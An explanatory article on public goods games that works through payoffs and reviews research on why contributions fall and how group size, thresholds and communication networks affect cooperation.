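# Public goods games in large groups: how group size and the reach of communication affect contributions

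## The public goods game and why contributions fall

A public goods game is a laboratory model of paying for something that everyone will share. Each member of a group decides separately how much money to put into a common pool. The experimenter multiplies the pool and divides it equally among all members, whether or not they paid. Economists, psychologists and biologists use the game to study shared goods that people fund individually. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026), a study of cooperation between language models, gives open-access farm land, city infrastructure and Wikipedia as examples. The standard version, in which every unit paid in yields the same return, goes back to experiments by Mark Isaac, James Walker and Susan Thomas in 1984.

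Experimenters have since run hundreds of these games. They agree that contributions start well above zero and then fall, but they agree much less on why. The reason matters for working out whether cooperation gets harder as a group grows, and whether members can sustain it if they can talk to or watch each other.

### One round, worked through

Call N the number of players who share the pool, e the endowment each of them starts the round with, and c_i the amount that player i pays in. The experimenter multiplies the pool by a factor r, the multiplier, and splits the result N ways. One unit paid in therefore returns m = r/N to every player, the payer included. Economists call m the marginal per capita return, or MPCR. Player i ends the round with

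π_i = e − c_i + m × (c_1 + c_2 + … + c_N)

where e − c_i is the money the player kept and the rest is the player's share of the pool.

Fischbacher and Gächter (2009), in *Social Preferences, Beliefs, and the Dynamics of Free Riding*, used groups of four, an endowment of 20 tokens and a return to each player of 0.4 per token in the pool, which means a multiplier of 1.6. Several later experiments copied these numbers. If all four players contribute everything, the pool holds 80 tokens and each player ends with 0.4 × 80 = 32. If nobody contributes, each ends with 20. If one player keeps all 20 tokens while the other three contribute theirs, the pool holds 60 and each share is 24, so the three contributors end with 24 and the fourth player ends with 20 + 24 = 44. Taking a share without contributing is called free riding, and here it earns the fourth player 12 tokens more than contributing would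 have. If only one player contributes, that player ends with 8 tokens and the other three end with 28 each.

A player who puts one more token in the pool gives up 1 and gets back 0.4, a loss of 0.6. The other players' contributions add the same amount to this player's earnings whether or not the player contributes. Contributing nothing therefore earns a player the most whatever the others do, which game theorists call a dominant choice. But each token in the pool returns 0.4 to each of the four players, 1.6 in all, so the group earns the most (128 tokens) when everyone contributes everything.

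Both results need m to lie between 1/N and 1. If m were above 1, each player would profit from contributing, so individual and group interests would not conflict. If m were below 1/N, the pool would return less than the players put in, and the group would earn more by contributing nothing. Weimann, Brosig-Koch and colleagues (2014), in *An Explanation of (First Round) Contributions in Public-Good Experiments*, point out that group size and return are therefore not independent, since the lower limit falls as N grows. For four players it is 0.25.

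Anyone who cared only about money would contribute nothing at any m inside those limits, but real players respond to m quite strongly. In *How the incentive to contribute affects contributions*, van den Berg, Dewitte and colleagues (2020) recruited 648 people through an online labour market, put them in groups of three with new partners every round, and tried twelve values of m from 0.367 to 0.833. Contributions rose steeply until m reached about 0.55 and levelled off above 0.7 at roughly 63 per cent of the endowment. Over ten rounds, they fell from 38 to 17 per cent at the lowest m, but only from 68 to 61 per cent at the highest.

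### The usual decline

When everyone knows which round is the last, repeating the game with the same partners gives selfish players no reason to contribute, provided they reason back from the end. A selfish player would contribute only to encourage others to contribute later. Nothing follows the last round, so nobody contributes in it. Nobody contributes in the round before it either, because doing so cannot change what happens in the last, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

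*Payoff-based learning best explains the rate of decline in cooperation* (Burton-Chellew and West, 2021) pooled 237 standard games from 129 studies, with 17,940 participants. Contributions started at an average of 49 per cent of the endowment and fell by 2.4 percentage points a round. At that rate they would reach about 27 per cent by round ten. The starting level varies with the set-up (it was 8 tokens out of 20 in Fischbacher and Gächter's Zurich experiment), but the decline is one of the most regular findings in experimental economics.

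The leading explanation for falling contributions is imperfect conditional cooperation. Conditional cooperators contribute more when others contribute more, and imperfect ones give somewhat less than the others do. Fischbacher and Gächter measured this by asking 140 students to fill in a table stating how much they would contribute for each average contribution by the other three group members, from 0 to 20. One randomly chosen member of each group then had to contribute the amount given in their table, so a careless or dishonest answer could cost them money. Of the students, 55 per cent were conditional cooperators and 23 per cent were free riders who entered zero everywhere. Another 12 per cent matched the others up to a point and then gave less as the others gave more, and 10 per cent fitted no pattern.

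The same students also played ten rounds in groups that were reshuffled each time, and before learning the result of each round they guessed what the others would contribute. This let Fischbacher and Gächter separate two possible causes of the decline: people coming to expect less from each other, and people contributing less than they expect from others. Averaged over all students, the contribution in the tables is 0.956 tokens plus 0.425 for each token the others contribute on average. Starting from the opening contribution of 8 tokens, this rule gives 4.4, then 2.8, then 2.1. Contributions fall even though no one in this calculation is a pure free rider, because everyone contributes less than the others' average, which itself keeps falling.

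The actual fall was slower than that. The students' guesses lagged because each new guess was an average of the old guess and what the player had just seen, weighted toward the old guess. The students also contributed somewhat more than their own tables implied, especially early on. A simulation that included both features followed the real contributions closely. When Fischbacher and Gächter replaced the tables with perfect matching and kept the lagging guesses, contributions stayed roughly where they began, so pessimism doesn't explain the decline. Free riders speed up the decline, but contributions would fall without them.

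### Learning what pays

Burton-Chellew and West think many players don't understand the game at first, contribute something because they are unsure, and then learn from their own earnings that contributing less earns them more. This is easier to learn when a player's own choice accounts for more of the possible variation in their payoff. In the four-player game above, a player's own choice can shift their payoff by 12 tokens and the other three players can shift it by 24, so the player controls a third of the range. Contributions in the 237 games fell faster where this share was larger. Burton-Chellew and West also ran a version in which players put virtual money into a "black box" without knowing that other people were involved. In groups of three with m at 0.4, contributions fell from 46 to 15 per cent over 16 rounds, similar to the usual decline, even though players could not have been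 reacting to unfairness or disappointment in others.

Burton-Chellew and Guérin (2022), in *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation*, then tried to separate the two explanations with 616 students in Lausanne, using Fischbacher and Gächter's instructions and numbers. After each round, some groups saw only their own earnings, and others saw only what their groupmates had contributed. Over nine rounds, contributions fell from 49 to 18 per cent in the groups that saw earnings and from 47 to 29 per cent in the groups that saw contributions. Showing earnings as well as contributions also sped up the fall, although a player who understands the rules can calculate earnings from contributions. Before the main game, 82 per cent of the students had contributed something to a pool they shared with computers, where the money helped nobody.

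This is strong evidence that confusion is common. Fischbacher and Gächter had thought they could rule it out because their students had to answer ten questions about the payoffs correctly before starting. But the Lausanne result doesn't rule out conditional cooperation. Contributions still fell 18 points in groups that never saw their earnings. They also fell in groups that saw nothing, at a rate statistically indistinguishable from that of the groups that saw contributions. Neither theory does much to explain the decline in groups that saw nothing.

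When the economist James Andreoni stopped a game in 1988 and restarted it with the same people, contributions recovered, which is odd if they had learned that contributing was a mistake. Sabin, Klinowski and Reed-Tsochas (2026), in *Punctuated decline of human cooperation*, found the same pattern outside the laboratory, in 1,589 groups of borrowers in Sierra Leone over five years. Each group, typically five people, had to repay a joint loan in full or lose access to further credit. Repayment fell month by month within a loan, then jumped by about four points when a new loan began and staff reminded everyone of their duties. Sabin and colleagues attribute the decline to waning effort and motivation, based on 73 interviews in which borrowers described each other as "relaxed" or "tired of paying". The loan scheme isn't a linear public goods game, so it can't settle the dispute about students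 in Zurich, but it does show that the decline can recur among people with years of experience.

It remains unclear how stable conditional cooperators' preferences are. In *The stability of conditional cooperation*, Andreozzi, Ploner and Saral (2020) found that a significant fraction of reciprocating players became unconditional defectors during repeated play, while the reverse was rare. Fischbacher and Gächter, however, had found no difference between the contribution tables of students who filled them in before the ten rounds and those of students who did so afterwards. If preferences do drift towards free riding, reassuring people about what others will contribute won't be enough to keep contributions up.

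### What an average can hide

The average contribution can fall gradually even when groups follow very different paths. Papamichalis, Christakis and Fu (2025), in *Group Cooperation Diverges onto Durable Low versus High Paths*, ran the game with 2,591 people in 134 villages in western Honduras. Participants played in anonymous groups of five for ten rounds. In each round, each player received 12 lempiras, in a region where a day's cash income is about 50, and the experimenters doubled the pool, so m was again 0.4. Players chose on tablets, could not talk, saw their group's result after each round, and did not know how many rounds there would be.

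Mean contributions fell from just over 7 lempiras to about 6, or from nearly 60 per cent of the endowment to 50. They started higher and fell more slowly than the laboratory average. The variance of contributions rose by nearly a quarter, and after the third round the distribution had two peaks, one at 6 lempiras or less and one above. The number of people contributing nothing rose from 165 to 224, while the number contributing all 12 lempiras hardly changed.

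Papamichalis and colleagues then fitted a model in which each player is, in any round, in either a low state (contributing about 4 lempiras) or a high state (about 9) and may switch between rounds. The chance of staying in the same state from one round to the next was 99.1 per cent for low players and 97.4 per cent for high players, so high players were more likely to drop than low players were to rise. Over the nine steps of a session, these rates imply that about 92 per cent of low players and 79 per cent of high players would never switch. Villages showed a similar split. A village was very likely to finish with high contributions if more than about 60 per cent of its players contributed over 5.75 lempiras in the first round, and rarely did so if the share was lower.

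So a group average of 6 could mean five people contributing 6 each, or three people settled at 9 and two near nothing, and these cases would need different remedies. The broader claim that *groups* lock into a path calls for some caution, because the paths were fitted to individual players and to villages, not to the groups of five that shared a pool. A village full of people who start high and seldom change will finish high without any tipping point. The 5.75 threshold is also odd, because players below it tended to move up and players above it tended to move down, which looks more like a pull towards the middle than a split into separate paths.

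Estimates of how much the players influenced one another depend on the method. One regression put the effect of groupmates' previous contributions near zero. Another, which used groupmates' behaviour two rounds earlier to isolate the effect, found that players matched changes in the others' contributions almost one for one. If this matching is real, high contributions in the first round do a lot to keep later contributions up. If it isn't, the two paths mostly reflect differences between the people in the groups.

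### Social dilemmas and coordination problems

The public goods game is a social dilemma, which *Translucent Players* (2016) defines as a game with a single Nash equilibrium and a single outcome that maximises total earnings, where every player earns more at that outcome than at the equilibrium. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices from which no player gains by changing alone. In the four-player example, everyone has 20 at the equilibrium, where nobody pays, and 32 at the best outcome, where everybody pays.

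A coordination problem can look similar to a public goods game. The example becomes one if the experimenter pays out only when the pool reaches 80 tokens, and the money in it is otherwise lost. If the other three players contribute everything, a player who keeps everything now ends up with 20 instead of 44, while one who contributes everything gets 32. Each player therefore does best to contribute if the others do and to keep the money if they don't. The game has two stable outcomes, and the players' difficulty is to settle on the same one.

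Game theorists usually illustrate this with the stag hunt, in which two hunters can catch a stag only together but either can catch a hare alone. *Evolution of Cooperation and Coordination in a Dynamically Networked Society* (2008) compares it with the prisoner's dilemma, the two-player relative of the public goods game. In the stag hunt, even a selfish player does best when both cooperate, and cooperation fails only when a player fears that the other won't.

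In a stag hunt, a promise can be enough to secure cooperation. *Words are not Wind* (2023) explains that once you have promised to hunt the stag, your partner's best choice is to join you, and you have no reason to let your partner down. The paper then adds a stash of food at home, which you could eat by yourself while your partner is out hunting. This temptation turns the game into a prisoner's dilemma, and the promise alone no longer makes turning up your best choice. You need another reason to keep your promise, such as your reputation or a dislike of breaking your word.

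Many real situations are mixtures, as *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (2023) argues for several small games. If the threshold in the example is lowered to 60 tokens, three players who contribute everything end with 24 each. None of them wants to stop, because the pool would then fail and they would have only 20. The fourth contributes nothing and ends with 44. Each player wants the pool to succeed but would prefer to be the one who contributes nothing. The Sierra Leone loans have this structure. Sabin and colleagues heard of partial free riding, where a member pays less than a fair share and lets the others cover the gap, in 91 per cent of the groups they interviewed. Experimenters also build such thresholds into their games. *Cooperation in the face of disaster* uses the ordinary game as the control for threshold versions, again with four players, 20 units and a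 multiplier of 1.6.

In monetary terms, the linear public goods game is a pure social dilemma, but it may not feel like one to a conditional cooperator. Someone who wants to match the others, and who minds contributing alone more than losing a few tokens, wants assurance that others will contribute, much like a player in a stag hunt. Confusion can lead players to a similar view. When Burton-Chellew and Guérin asked players whether someone who wants to earn the most should base the decision on what groupmates contribute, 72 per cent answered yes or sometimes, which is right for a threshold game but not for the linear game they were playing. For either reason, many people treat the game as a coordination problem, so even cheap talk, meaning messages that cost nothing and bind nobody, has some chance of raising contributions.

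### What passes along a link

A communication link between two players can carry messages, observations of what the other player paid or earned, sanctions, and strategies to copy. A player sanctions another by imposing a cost or withholding a benefit because of what the other contributed. Players usually copy a strategy because it seems to be doing well.

In ordinary life, a connection between two people tends to carry several of these at once. The borrowers in Sierra Leone reminded each other to pay, and they shamed and shunned defaulters. Some worked in the same market and could see whose business was moving fast, so they had a fair idea who was unable to pay and who was unwilling. Laboratory experiments can separate these influences, which is useful because they don't all push contributions in the same direction. Burton-Chellew and West found that contributions generally fell faster in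 games that showed players their groupmates' earnings. Free riders always earn more than contributors within a round, so players who look for a successful groupmate to copy will find a free rider.

The pattern of links matters as well as their content, and three measures describe most of the pattern. The number of links is how many others a player is directly connected to. Reach is how far those connections extend, in physical space or in steps through the network. Clustering is how much a player's neighbours are linked to each other.

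In a complete network of twelve players, each player is linked to the other eleven, which makes 66 links in all and the highest possible clustering. In a ring, each player is linked only to the player on either side, which makes twelve links. News takes six steps to reach the player opposite, and clustering is zero because a player's two neighbours are not linked to each other. A line is a ring with one link removed, so the players at the two ends have one neighbour each and are eleven steps apart. In a star, one central player is linked to all the others, who are not linked to each other. The star needs only eleven links and puts any two players within two steps of each other, but everything has to go through the central player.

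The ring also shows that number of links, reach and clustering are separate properties. If each player interacts with the two nearest people on each side, the number of links per player doubles to four, the reach goes from one seat to two, and half of the possible links among a player's neighbours exist. If each player instead has one link to an adjacent player and one straight across the table, the number of links is still two and the clustering is still zero, as in the plain ring, but the reach is six seats.

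People can also be linked without being able to use the link during the game. The Honduran villagers named seven friends each on average, in village networks averaging 194 people, and each extra friend was associated with contributing about 0.03 lempiras more per round. But nobody knew who was in their group of five, so they could not send messages or sanctions through those friendships during the game. The size of a network can also differ from the size of a pool. A thousand people can share one pool while each sees only two others, or be well connected in one room but play in 250 pools of four.

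## What it means for a group to be larger

In the linear game, each player's return from a unit contributed is m = r/N, where r is the multiplier and N is the group size, so when N rises, either r has to rise or m has to fall. An experimenter who increases a group from four to forty must choose between these, and the choice largely determines whether the larger group faces a harder or easier problem.

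### From four players to forty

The game in the previous section has four players with 20 tokens each, m at 0.4 and a multiplier of 1.6. If 36 more players join and m stays at 0.4, a player who contributes a token still gets 0.4 back, but the other 39 also get 0.4 each, so one token produces 16 tokens in all. If everyone contributes everything, each player ends the round with 320 tokens. The extra money comes from the experimenter, who has in effect raised the multiplier from 1.6 to 16.

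If the multiplier instead stays at 1.6, m falls to 0.04. Full contribution still earns each player 32, as in the group of four, but a player now loses 0.96 instead of 0.6 on each token they contribute. In intermediate cases, m falls more slowly than the group grows.

| Players | m | Multiplier | Each player's earnings if all contribute 20 | Cost to a player of paying in one token | MPCR distance |
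|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.4 | 1.6 | 32 | 0.6 | 0.15 |
| 40, same m | 0.4 | 16 | 320 | 0.6 | 0.375 |
| 40, in between | 0.1 | 4 | 80 | 0.9 | 0.075 |
| 40, same multiplier | 0.04 | 1.6 | 32 | 0.96 | 0.015 |

If m stays fixed as a group grows from four players to forty, cooperation becomes far more valuable, but the temptation to keep one's tokens doesn't change. When everyone else contributes everything, a player gains 12 tokens by keeping the 20 in either group. If the multiplier stays fixed instead, the value of cooperation doesn't change, and the gain from keeping the 20 rises to 19.2 tokens with forty players. Growth beyond that adds little to the temptation, because a player can never lose more than the token contributed. With a multiplier of 1.6, a player who contributes a token loses 0.96 of it in a group of 40 and 0.996 in a group of 400.

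The last column shows what *Public good provision by large groups* (Weimann, Brosig-Koch and colleagues, 2019) calls the MPCR distance. This is m − 1/N, the gap between the actual return and the return above which contributing benefits the group. It also equals (N × m − 1)/N, the group's net gain from one token divided by the number of players. In the group of four, a token costs 1 and produces 1.6, a net gain of 0.6, or 0.15 per player. With all 80 tokens in the pool, each player is therefore 80 × 0.15 = 12 better off than when nobody contributes.

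Weimann and colleagues treat this distance as a rough measure of how obvious it is to players that contributing would benefit everyone. They conjecture that contributions rise with the distance, but at a decreasing rate. They also suspect that the effect weakens once m reaches 2/N, a multiplier of 2. From that point on, a token in the pool gives the group a net gain at least equal to the token's value to someone who keeps it. Their design did not let them test whether the effect weakens there.

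They compare the distance with two older measures. One is the total return on a token, N × m. The other, which the economists Douglas Davis and Charles Holt proposed in 1993, is the smallest share of the group that has to contribute for the contributors to break even. That share is one divided by the multiplier, so it is 62.5 per cent both in the group of four and in a group of forty with the same multiplier. Going from four to forty at a fixed multiplier therefore leaves both older measures unchanged but cuts the MPCR distance to a tenth of what it was. When m stays fixed, all three measures favour the larger group, so experiments at a fixed multiplier are the ones that can separate the distance from the older measures.

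### The argument that large groups fail

The expectation that large groups do worse is older than the experiments. In *The Logic of Collective Action*, Olson (1965) wrote about trade unions, farm lobbies and industries that want tariffs, and concluded that "the larger the group, the less it will further its common interests".

Premise 1: One member's contribution makes no noticeable difference to any other member.

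Premise 2: Since nobody notices it, nobody contributes more or less because of it.

Premise 3: The contributor still bears the whole cost of contributing, and those who contribute nothing enjoy the good anyway.

Rational, self-interested members therefore contribute nothing, and the group goes without the good unless someone compels them or offers them a separate reward for contributing.

Olson compared a member of a large group to a small firm in a competitive market. If one firm among a thousand cuts its output to raise the price, the price hardly moves, no other firm changes its plans, and the firm simply sells less. He also pointed out that no major modern state has funded itself through voluntary contributions, even though it can appeal to patriotism.

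Olson thought small groups were different because one member's share of the gain may be worth more than the whole cost. Suppose a good costs 100 and is worth 1,000 to the group, split equally. In a group of four, each share is 250, so any member would gain by buying the good alone. In a group of forty, each share is 25, so nobody would buy it alone. Olson placed a third kind of group between these extremes, in which no member would pay for everything but each would notice if another stopped paying. He thought theory could not predict what those groups would do. He added that larger groups have to spend more on talking, bargaining and running an organisation before they get any of the good.

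The linear public goods game leaves out this advantage of small groups, since a selfish player contributes nothing in it at any group size. Weimann and colleagues note that reproducing Olson's small groups in an experiment would require a different payoff function, unequal players, or players who can talk to each other. So if contributions in the linear game do fall as groups grow, the effect must come from players who are confused or who care about what the others get or do.

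### Small returns and unnoticed acts

A contribution can go unnoticed because it is worth very little to each of the other members or because they have no way of seeing it. Either can happen without the other.

In the group of forty with m still at 0.4, a player who contributes 20 tokens gives each of the others 8, which isn't a small return. But if players see only the group's average contribution, as they did in Weimann and colleagues' experiments, one player who goes from 20 tokens to nothing lowers that average by only half a token, compared with five tokens in a group of four. With m at 0.04, each of the others receives only 0.8 of a token from the same contribution, yet a posted list of names and amounts would show everyone who had contributed. Olson defined noticeability by what members of the group actually know, and allowed that a group could publicise who had contributed, although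 he doubted that groups did much else to make individual acts noticeable. Such publicity is easy to arrange, and it can make the first premise false without changing m.

*The Free Rider Problem*, an encyclopedia entry by Cullity, lists a separate condition among those that give each member an incentive not to contribute: one member's decision must have little effect on how much the others give. This condition may not hold when some members are conditional cooperators. In Fischbacher and Gächter's tables, the typical student gave 0.425 tokens more for each extra token that the others contributed on average. Suppose one player in a group of four raises a contribution by 20 tokens. The average that each of the other three responds to goes up by 6.7, so each adds about 2.8 tokens, and together they add 8.5. In a group of forty, each of the other 39 adds only about 0.22 tokens, but together they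 still add 8.5. The total reaction is the same in the larger group, but it is spread over more people.

This assumes that people respond smoothly to tiny changes in an average, which Olson denied. Players usually have to choose whole tokens, so a change of 0.22 tokens would either move about one player in five by a full token or move nobody. Only data can decide which. Even if people did respond smoothly, at m = 0.04 the contributor would get back about a third of a token from those 8.5, so nobody would contribute 20 tokens just for that one reaction. Repeated play complicates this.

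Olson thought the conclusion held for altruists too, and compared an altruist in a large group to a man trying to hold back a flood with a pail. The comparison suits some goods better than others. At a multiplier of 1.6, a token in the pool produces 1.6 tokens for the group regardless of its size, so each member receives 0.4 tokens in a group of four and 0.04 in a group of forty. Someone who cares about the total has the same reason to contribute in both groups, but someone who cares only about gains large enough for another person to notice has much less reason in the group of forty.

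### Goods that crowd and goods that don't

The example with shares of 250 and 25 kept the total gain at 1,000 while the group grew tenfold. This fits a sum of money that members divide, but not a street light, which is worth as much to each passer-by however many others there are. If every new member also gets 250 from the good, the total gain in a group of forty is 10,000, and any member would still gain by paying the 100.

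Oliver and Marwell (1988), in *The Paradox of Group Size in Collective Action*, make this their main objection. They argue that the effect of group size depends on jointness of supply, meaning how far the cost of a good stays the same when more people use it. One example from their university is a department that must put all its computer terminals in a shared room. A $500 terminal improves its buyer's access by a tenth in a department of ten and by a hundredth in a department of 100. For the purchase to be worthwhile, the buyer would have to value full access at more than $5,000 in the small department and more than $50,000 in the large one. The other example is a compiler they bought, whose licence covered the whole computer. Other people's use took nothing away from theirs, so they let everyone use it.

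The terminals behave like the game with a fixed multiplier, and the compiler behaves like the game with a fixed m. *Group size and the voluntary provision of public goods* (Isaac, Walker and Williams, 1994) reported that larger groups need not do worse, based on laboratory groups of 4 to 100. That finding is explicitly about pure public goods, which don't get crowded as more people use them.

Olson observed that firms sharing a high price want fewer rivals, while a lobby usually welcomes new members because what one member gains from a new law, another doesn't lose. He conceded in a footnote that a large group could get a little of a good if the good's cost stayed constant as millions joined, but he called the case empirically trivial. Oliver and Marwell think it is common. Cleaning up pollution costs more when there are more polluters, but campaigning for a law that makes polluters clean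 up does not, and the campaigners pay only for the campaign. The disagreement is therefore largely factual, about how the costs of the goods that large groups want rise with the number of people who benefit.

When a good can be shared without crowding, a large group has the further advantage that it is more likely to include somebody unusually keen or rich. If one person in a hundred would pay the whole fee to connect a computer centre to an international network, a centre with 10 users has about a 10 per cent chance of including such a person, one with 100 users has about a 63 per cent chance, and one with 1,000 is practically certain to. Oliver and Marwell also work out how many people it takes to buy a $125 program when the average user would give $5. If all users are alike, it takes 25 contributors, whatever the size of the group. If their willingness varies a little around the same average,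 it takes 20 contributors in a group of 100 but only 16 in a group of 10,000, because the larger group has more people at the generous end. A falling *share* of contributors therefore need not mean that the group is failing, since it can still provide the good while nearly everyone rides free.

### Costs that rise and returns that level off

In the linear game every token costs the same to give, but the tenth hour of volunteering in a week is harder to give than the first. Esteban and Ray (2001), in *Collective Action and the Group Size Paradox*, model groups that compete for a prize by lobbying, and let the marginal cost of effort rise with the effort already made. If the elasticity of that marginal cost (the percentage by which it rises when effort rises by one per cent) is at least 1, larger groups are more likely to win, even when the winners have to divide the prize among themselves.

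Total effort can rise with group size even when each player gives less. Suppose an effort of a costs a³/3, so that the marginal cost is a², with an elasticity of 2. Each player raises a until a² equals m, the return to each player from one more unit of effort. In a group of four with m at 0.4, each player gives 0.63 and the total is 2.5. In a group of forty with the same multiplier, m is 0.04, each player gives 0.2 and the total is 8. Marginal cost falls quickly as effort shrinks, so each player still gives about a third as much as before, and there are ten times as many players. Each member nevertheless gets less out of the pool, because its return is split forty ways. With a cost of a²/2, the elasticity is 1 and the total is 1.6 in both groups. With an elasticity below 1, the total would be lower in the larger group.

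The result can fail if taking part has even a small fixed cost, such as the trouble of turning up. In *The Group Size Paradox Revisited*, Pecorino and Temimi (2008) find that with such a cost, large groups again fail to provide the good if sharing it among more people reduces each person's benefit enough. In the calculation above, taking part is worth about 0.17 to a member of the group of four but only 0.005 to a member of the group of forty. With a fixed cost of 0.01, none of the forty would take part.

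Returns, like costs, can be nonlinear. Suppose there is no crowding and the pool is worth 4 × √G to each player, where G is the number of tokens in it, so each added token is worth less than the one before. A player gains by adding to the pool until G reaches 4, after which another token returns less than it costs. That holds for any N, so groups of four and forty both end up with 4 tokens in the pool. But the best total for the group of four is 64 tokens, while the group of forty would do best to put in all 800 it has. The shortfall therefore grows from 60 tokens to 796. Measured as a share of the endowment, contributions drop from 5 per cent to 0.5 per cent, even though the amount provided is the same.

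Unequal groups split the burden unevenly in such cases. *A Theory of the Critical Mass* (Oliver, Marwell and Teixeira) finds that when returns diminish, a few people will most likely provide some of the good for others who do nothing. *Privately provided public goods in a large economy* (Andreoni, 1988) shows that in the standard economic model of charity, the fraction of people who give shrinks to zero as the economy grows. Andreoni took this as evidence against the model, because it doesn't fit even the broadest facts about charity, and concluded that people must have other motives for giving.

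### Thresholds

Some goods are worth nothing until enough people have contributed. Nöldeke and Peña (2020), in *Group size and collective action in a binary contribution game*, study a game in which each of n players chooses whether to pay a nonrefundable cost c to contribute. If at least k players contribute, everyone receives a benefit of 1.

If the players could settle on exactly k names, group size would be no obstacle, since none of those k would want to drop out, as in the earlier example with a threshold of 60 tokens. The difficulty comes when players have no way of telling who should go. Nöldeke and Peña therefore look at equilibria in which everyone contributes with the same probability p. A player is willing to do that only if the chance of making the difference, which means that exactly k − 1 of the other n − 1 players contribute, equals the cost:

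C(n − 1, k − 1) × p^(k−1) × (1 − p)^(n−k) = c

where C(n − 1, k − 1) is the number of ways to pick k − 1 players out of n − 1. Nobody contributing is always an equilibrium too. Among the rest, Nöldeke and Peña take the one that is best for the group, and prove that as n grows with k fixed, three things fall: the probability that each player contributes, the chance of reaching the threshold, and each player's expected payoff.

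With a threshold of 6 and a cost of 0.2, contributions stop abruptly once the group exceeds 22. In a group of 22, the chance that exactly five others contribute can reach 0.201, just enough to justify the cost. In a group of 23 it can reach only 0.199, so no one contributes and the good is not provided. A lower cost or a lower threshold can prevent this. With a threshold of 2 and the same cost, the chance of success falls from about 96 per cent in a group of three to about 72 per cent in very large groups, where about two and a half people contribute on average, regardless of group size.

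This supports Olson's conclusion for a different reason. Contributors here make a noticeable difference when their contribution is the one needed to reach the threshold. But members of a larger group find it harder to guess who will contribute, a problem that a few messages might solve. The result also depends on which equilibrium is considered and on Nöldeke and Peña's choice to keep k fixed. In the less favourable of the two equilibria with some contributions, payoffs rise with group size. If the threshold grows in proportion to the group, as when half the members must sign, uncoordinated contributions always disappear beyond some group size.

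### One large pool or many small ones

So far, N has been the number of people who share one pool, which is different from the size of the population. Olson remarked that a collective good can only be defined for a specific group, and that one good may benefit the whole world and another only two people. Even large experiments can use small groups. The 2,591 villagers in the Honduran experiment played in groups of five, and the 648 people that van den Berg and colleagues recruited played in groups of three.

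Pools can also overlap. For example, twelve players could form a ring in which each runs a pool with the neighbours on either side. Every pool has three members, and every player belongs to three pools, their own and one run by each neighbour. A player's contributions reach four other people, two on each side. If the ring grows to 12,000 players, every pool still has three members, m is still 0.53 with a multiplier of 1.6, and each player's contributions still reach four people. In a single pool of 12,000 with that multiplier, m would be 0.00013.

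Much of the theoretical work on cooperation in large populations uses rings, grids and networks of this kind. Cooperation can survive among thousands of players in such a model, but this does not show that thousands of players can fund one pool, because no player faces the small return or the unnoticed contribution that worried Olson. Adding players increases the distance over which behaviour can spread. A free rider can affect a player 5,000 seats away on the ring only if the players between them pass the behaviour on, by reacting to each other or by copying.

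Some real problems allow either arrangement. The residents of a town can look after its courtyards building by building, so the town can grow without more people sharing each pool. They cannot divide the town's air this way, so N is the number of people who breathe it.

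## Experiments on group size, from 4 people to 1,000

Few laboratories can seat 100 people at once, and paying that many is expensive, so most public goods experiments use groups of ten or fewer. To study larger groups, some experimenters rewarded students with grades instead of money, some linked several laboratories, and some let people play from home over days or weeks. These methods introduced other problems, which may explain some of the disagreement about how group size affects contributions.

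### More players, same return per token

*Group Size Effects in Public Goods Provision* (Isaac and Walker, 1988) compared groups of 4 and 10, with m at 0.3 and at 0.75. At the same m, the groups of 10 contributed slightly more, but the difference could easily have been chance. Sceptics objected that ten people are still a small group, so Isaac et al. tested 1,908 students in 87 groups of 4, 10, 40 or 100.

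To keep costs down, the researchers gave most of the students extra credit instead of cash, worth up to three points on a 100-point course average. Each of the ten rounds lasted several days, and anyone who missed a round counted as contributing nothing. Classmates could talk to each other between rounds, so they were less isolated than in a laboratory session. When m was 0.3, groups of 40 and 100 contributed a larger share of their tokens than groups of 4 and 10. When m was 0.75, group size made no significant difference.

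The grade bonus makes the result at 0.3 harder to interpret. To give every student the same maximum bonus, Isaac et al. converted each student's earnings to a fraction of the range between the lowest and highest amounts possible in that group, then multiplied the fraction by three. The highest possible amount is what a free rider earns when everyone else contributes everything. It grows with the group, so a token is worth fewer grade points in a large group. If endowments are equal and m is 0.3, a student who contributed everything in all ten rounds gave up about 1.3 grade points in a group of 4, 0.6 in a group of 10 and 0.07 in a group of 100. The benefit to each classmate shrank by the same factor, so the trade-off between one's own grade and theirs was the same, but students in a group of 100 gave up almost nothing by being generous.

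Li, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Conducting large, repeated, multi-game economic experiments using mobile platforms*, paid cash instead. Their players were students at a summer camp run by Xiamen University, 633 in person in 2019 and 585 from home in 2020. The software randomly assigned them to groups of 10 or 100, with 20 tokens a round and m at 0.3. Over eight rounds, average contributions in the two group sizes were indistinguishable in both years, and similar to those in Isaac et al.'s groups of ten. Li and colleagues think cash may have made people in the large groups less generous than grades did. Isaac et al. found no significant difference between grades and cash, but only in groups of ten.

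According to Li and colleagues' regressions, the share of altruists was about 9 percentage points higher in groups of 100 than in groups of ten, and the share of strong free riders was about 8 points higher, a difference not visible in the averages.

Diederich, Goeschl and Waichman (2016), in *Group size and the (in)efficiency of pure public good provision*, recruited 1,110 members of the general public, who played over the internet in groups of 10, 40 and 100, with m again at 0.3. Making the group ten times larger raised efficiency by 10 per cent, and making it four times larger raised it by 6 per cent. Contributions started at similar levels in groups of every size but fell more slowly in the larger ones. The proportion of free riders was the same at every size, although players kept expecting more of them in larger groups. The extra money came from contributors who gave more. The effect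 is statistically solid but small, given that full contribution in a group of 100 pays each player ten times as much as in a group of ten.

The effect of group size can reverse when m is high. Li and colleagues cite an experiment with groups of 4 and 8 in which larger groups contributed more when m was 0.3 and less when it was 0.75. The players were 364 students in Nottingham, who played ten rounds for cash. At 0.3, groups of four contributed 11 per cent of their tokens and groups of eight 23 per cent. At 0.75, pairs contributed 72 per cent, groups of three 55, groups of four 65 and groups of eight 49. Groups of every size began the high-return games at about 75 per cent, which left little room for group size to raise contributions. Contributions then fell faster in the larger groups, so the cause must lie in how players reacted to each other during the game.

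In a single-round game, players cannot react to one another's earlier contributions, and each player's decision is an independent observation, whereas a hundred people who play together for ten rounds provide only one. In *Group size effect on cooperation in one-shot social dilemmas*, Barcelo and Capraro (2015) used Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online labour market, to recruit 62 people for groups of four and 66 for groups of forty. Players had 10 cents each and m was 0.5. Players in the small groups contributed 3.9 cents on average and 48 per cent of them gave nothing, compared with 6.9 cents and 21 per cent in the large groups.

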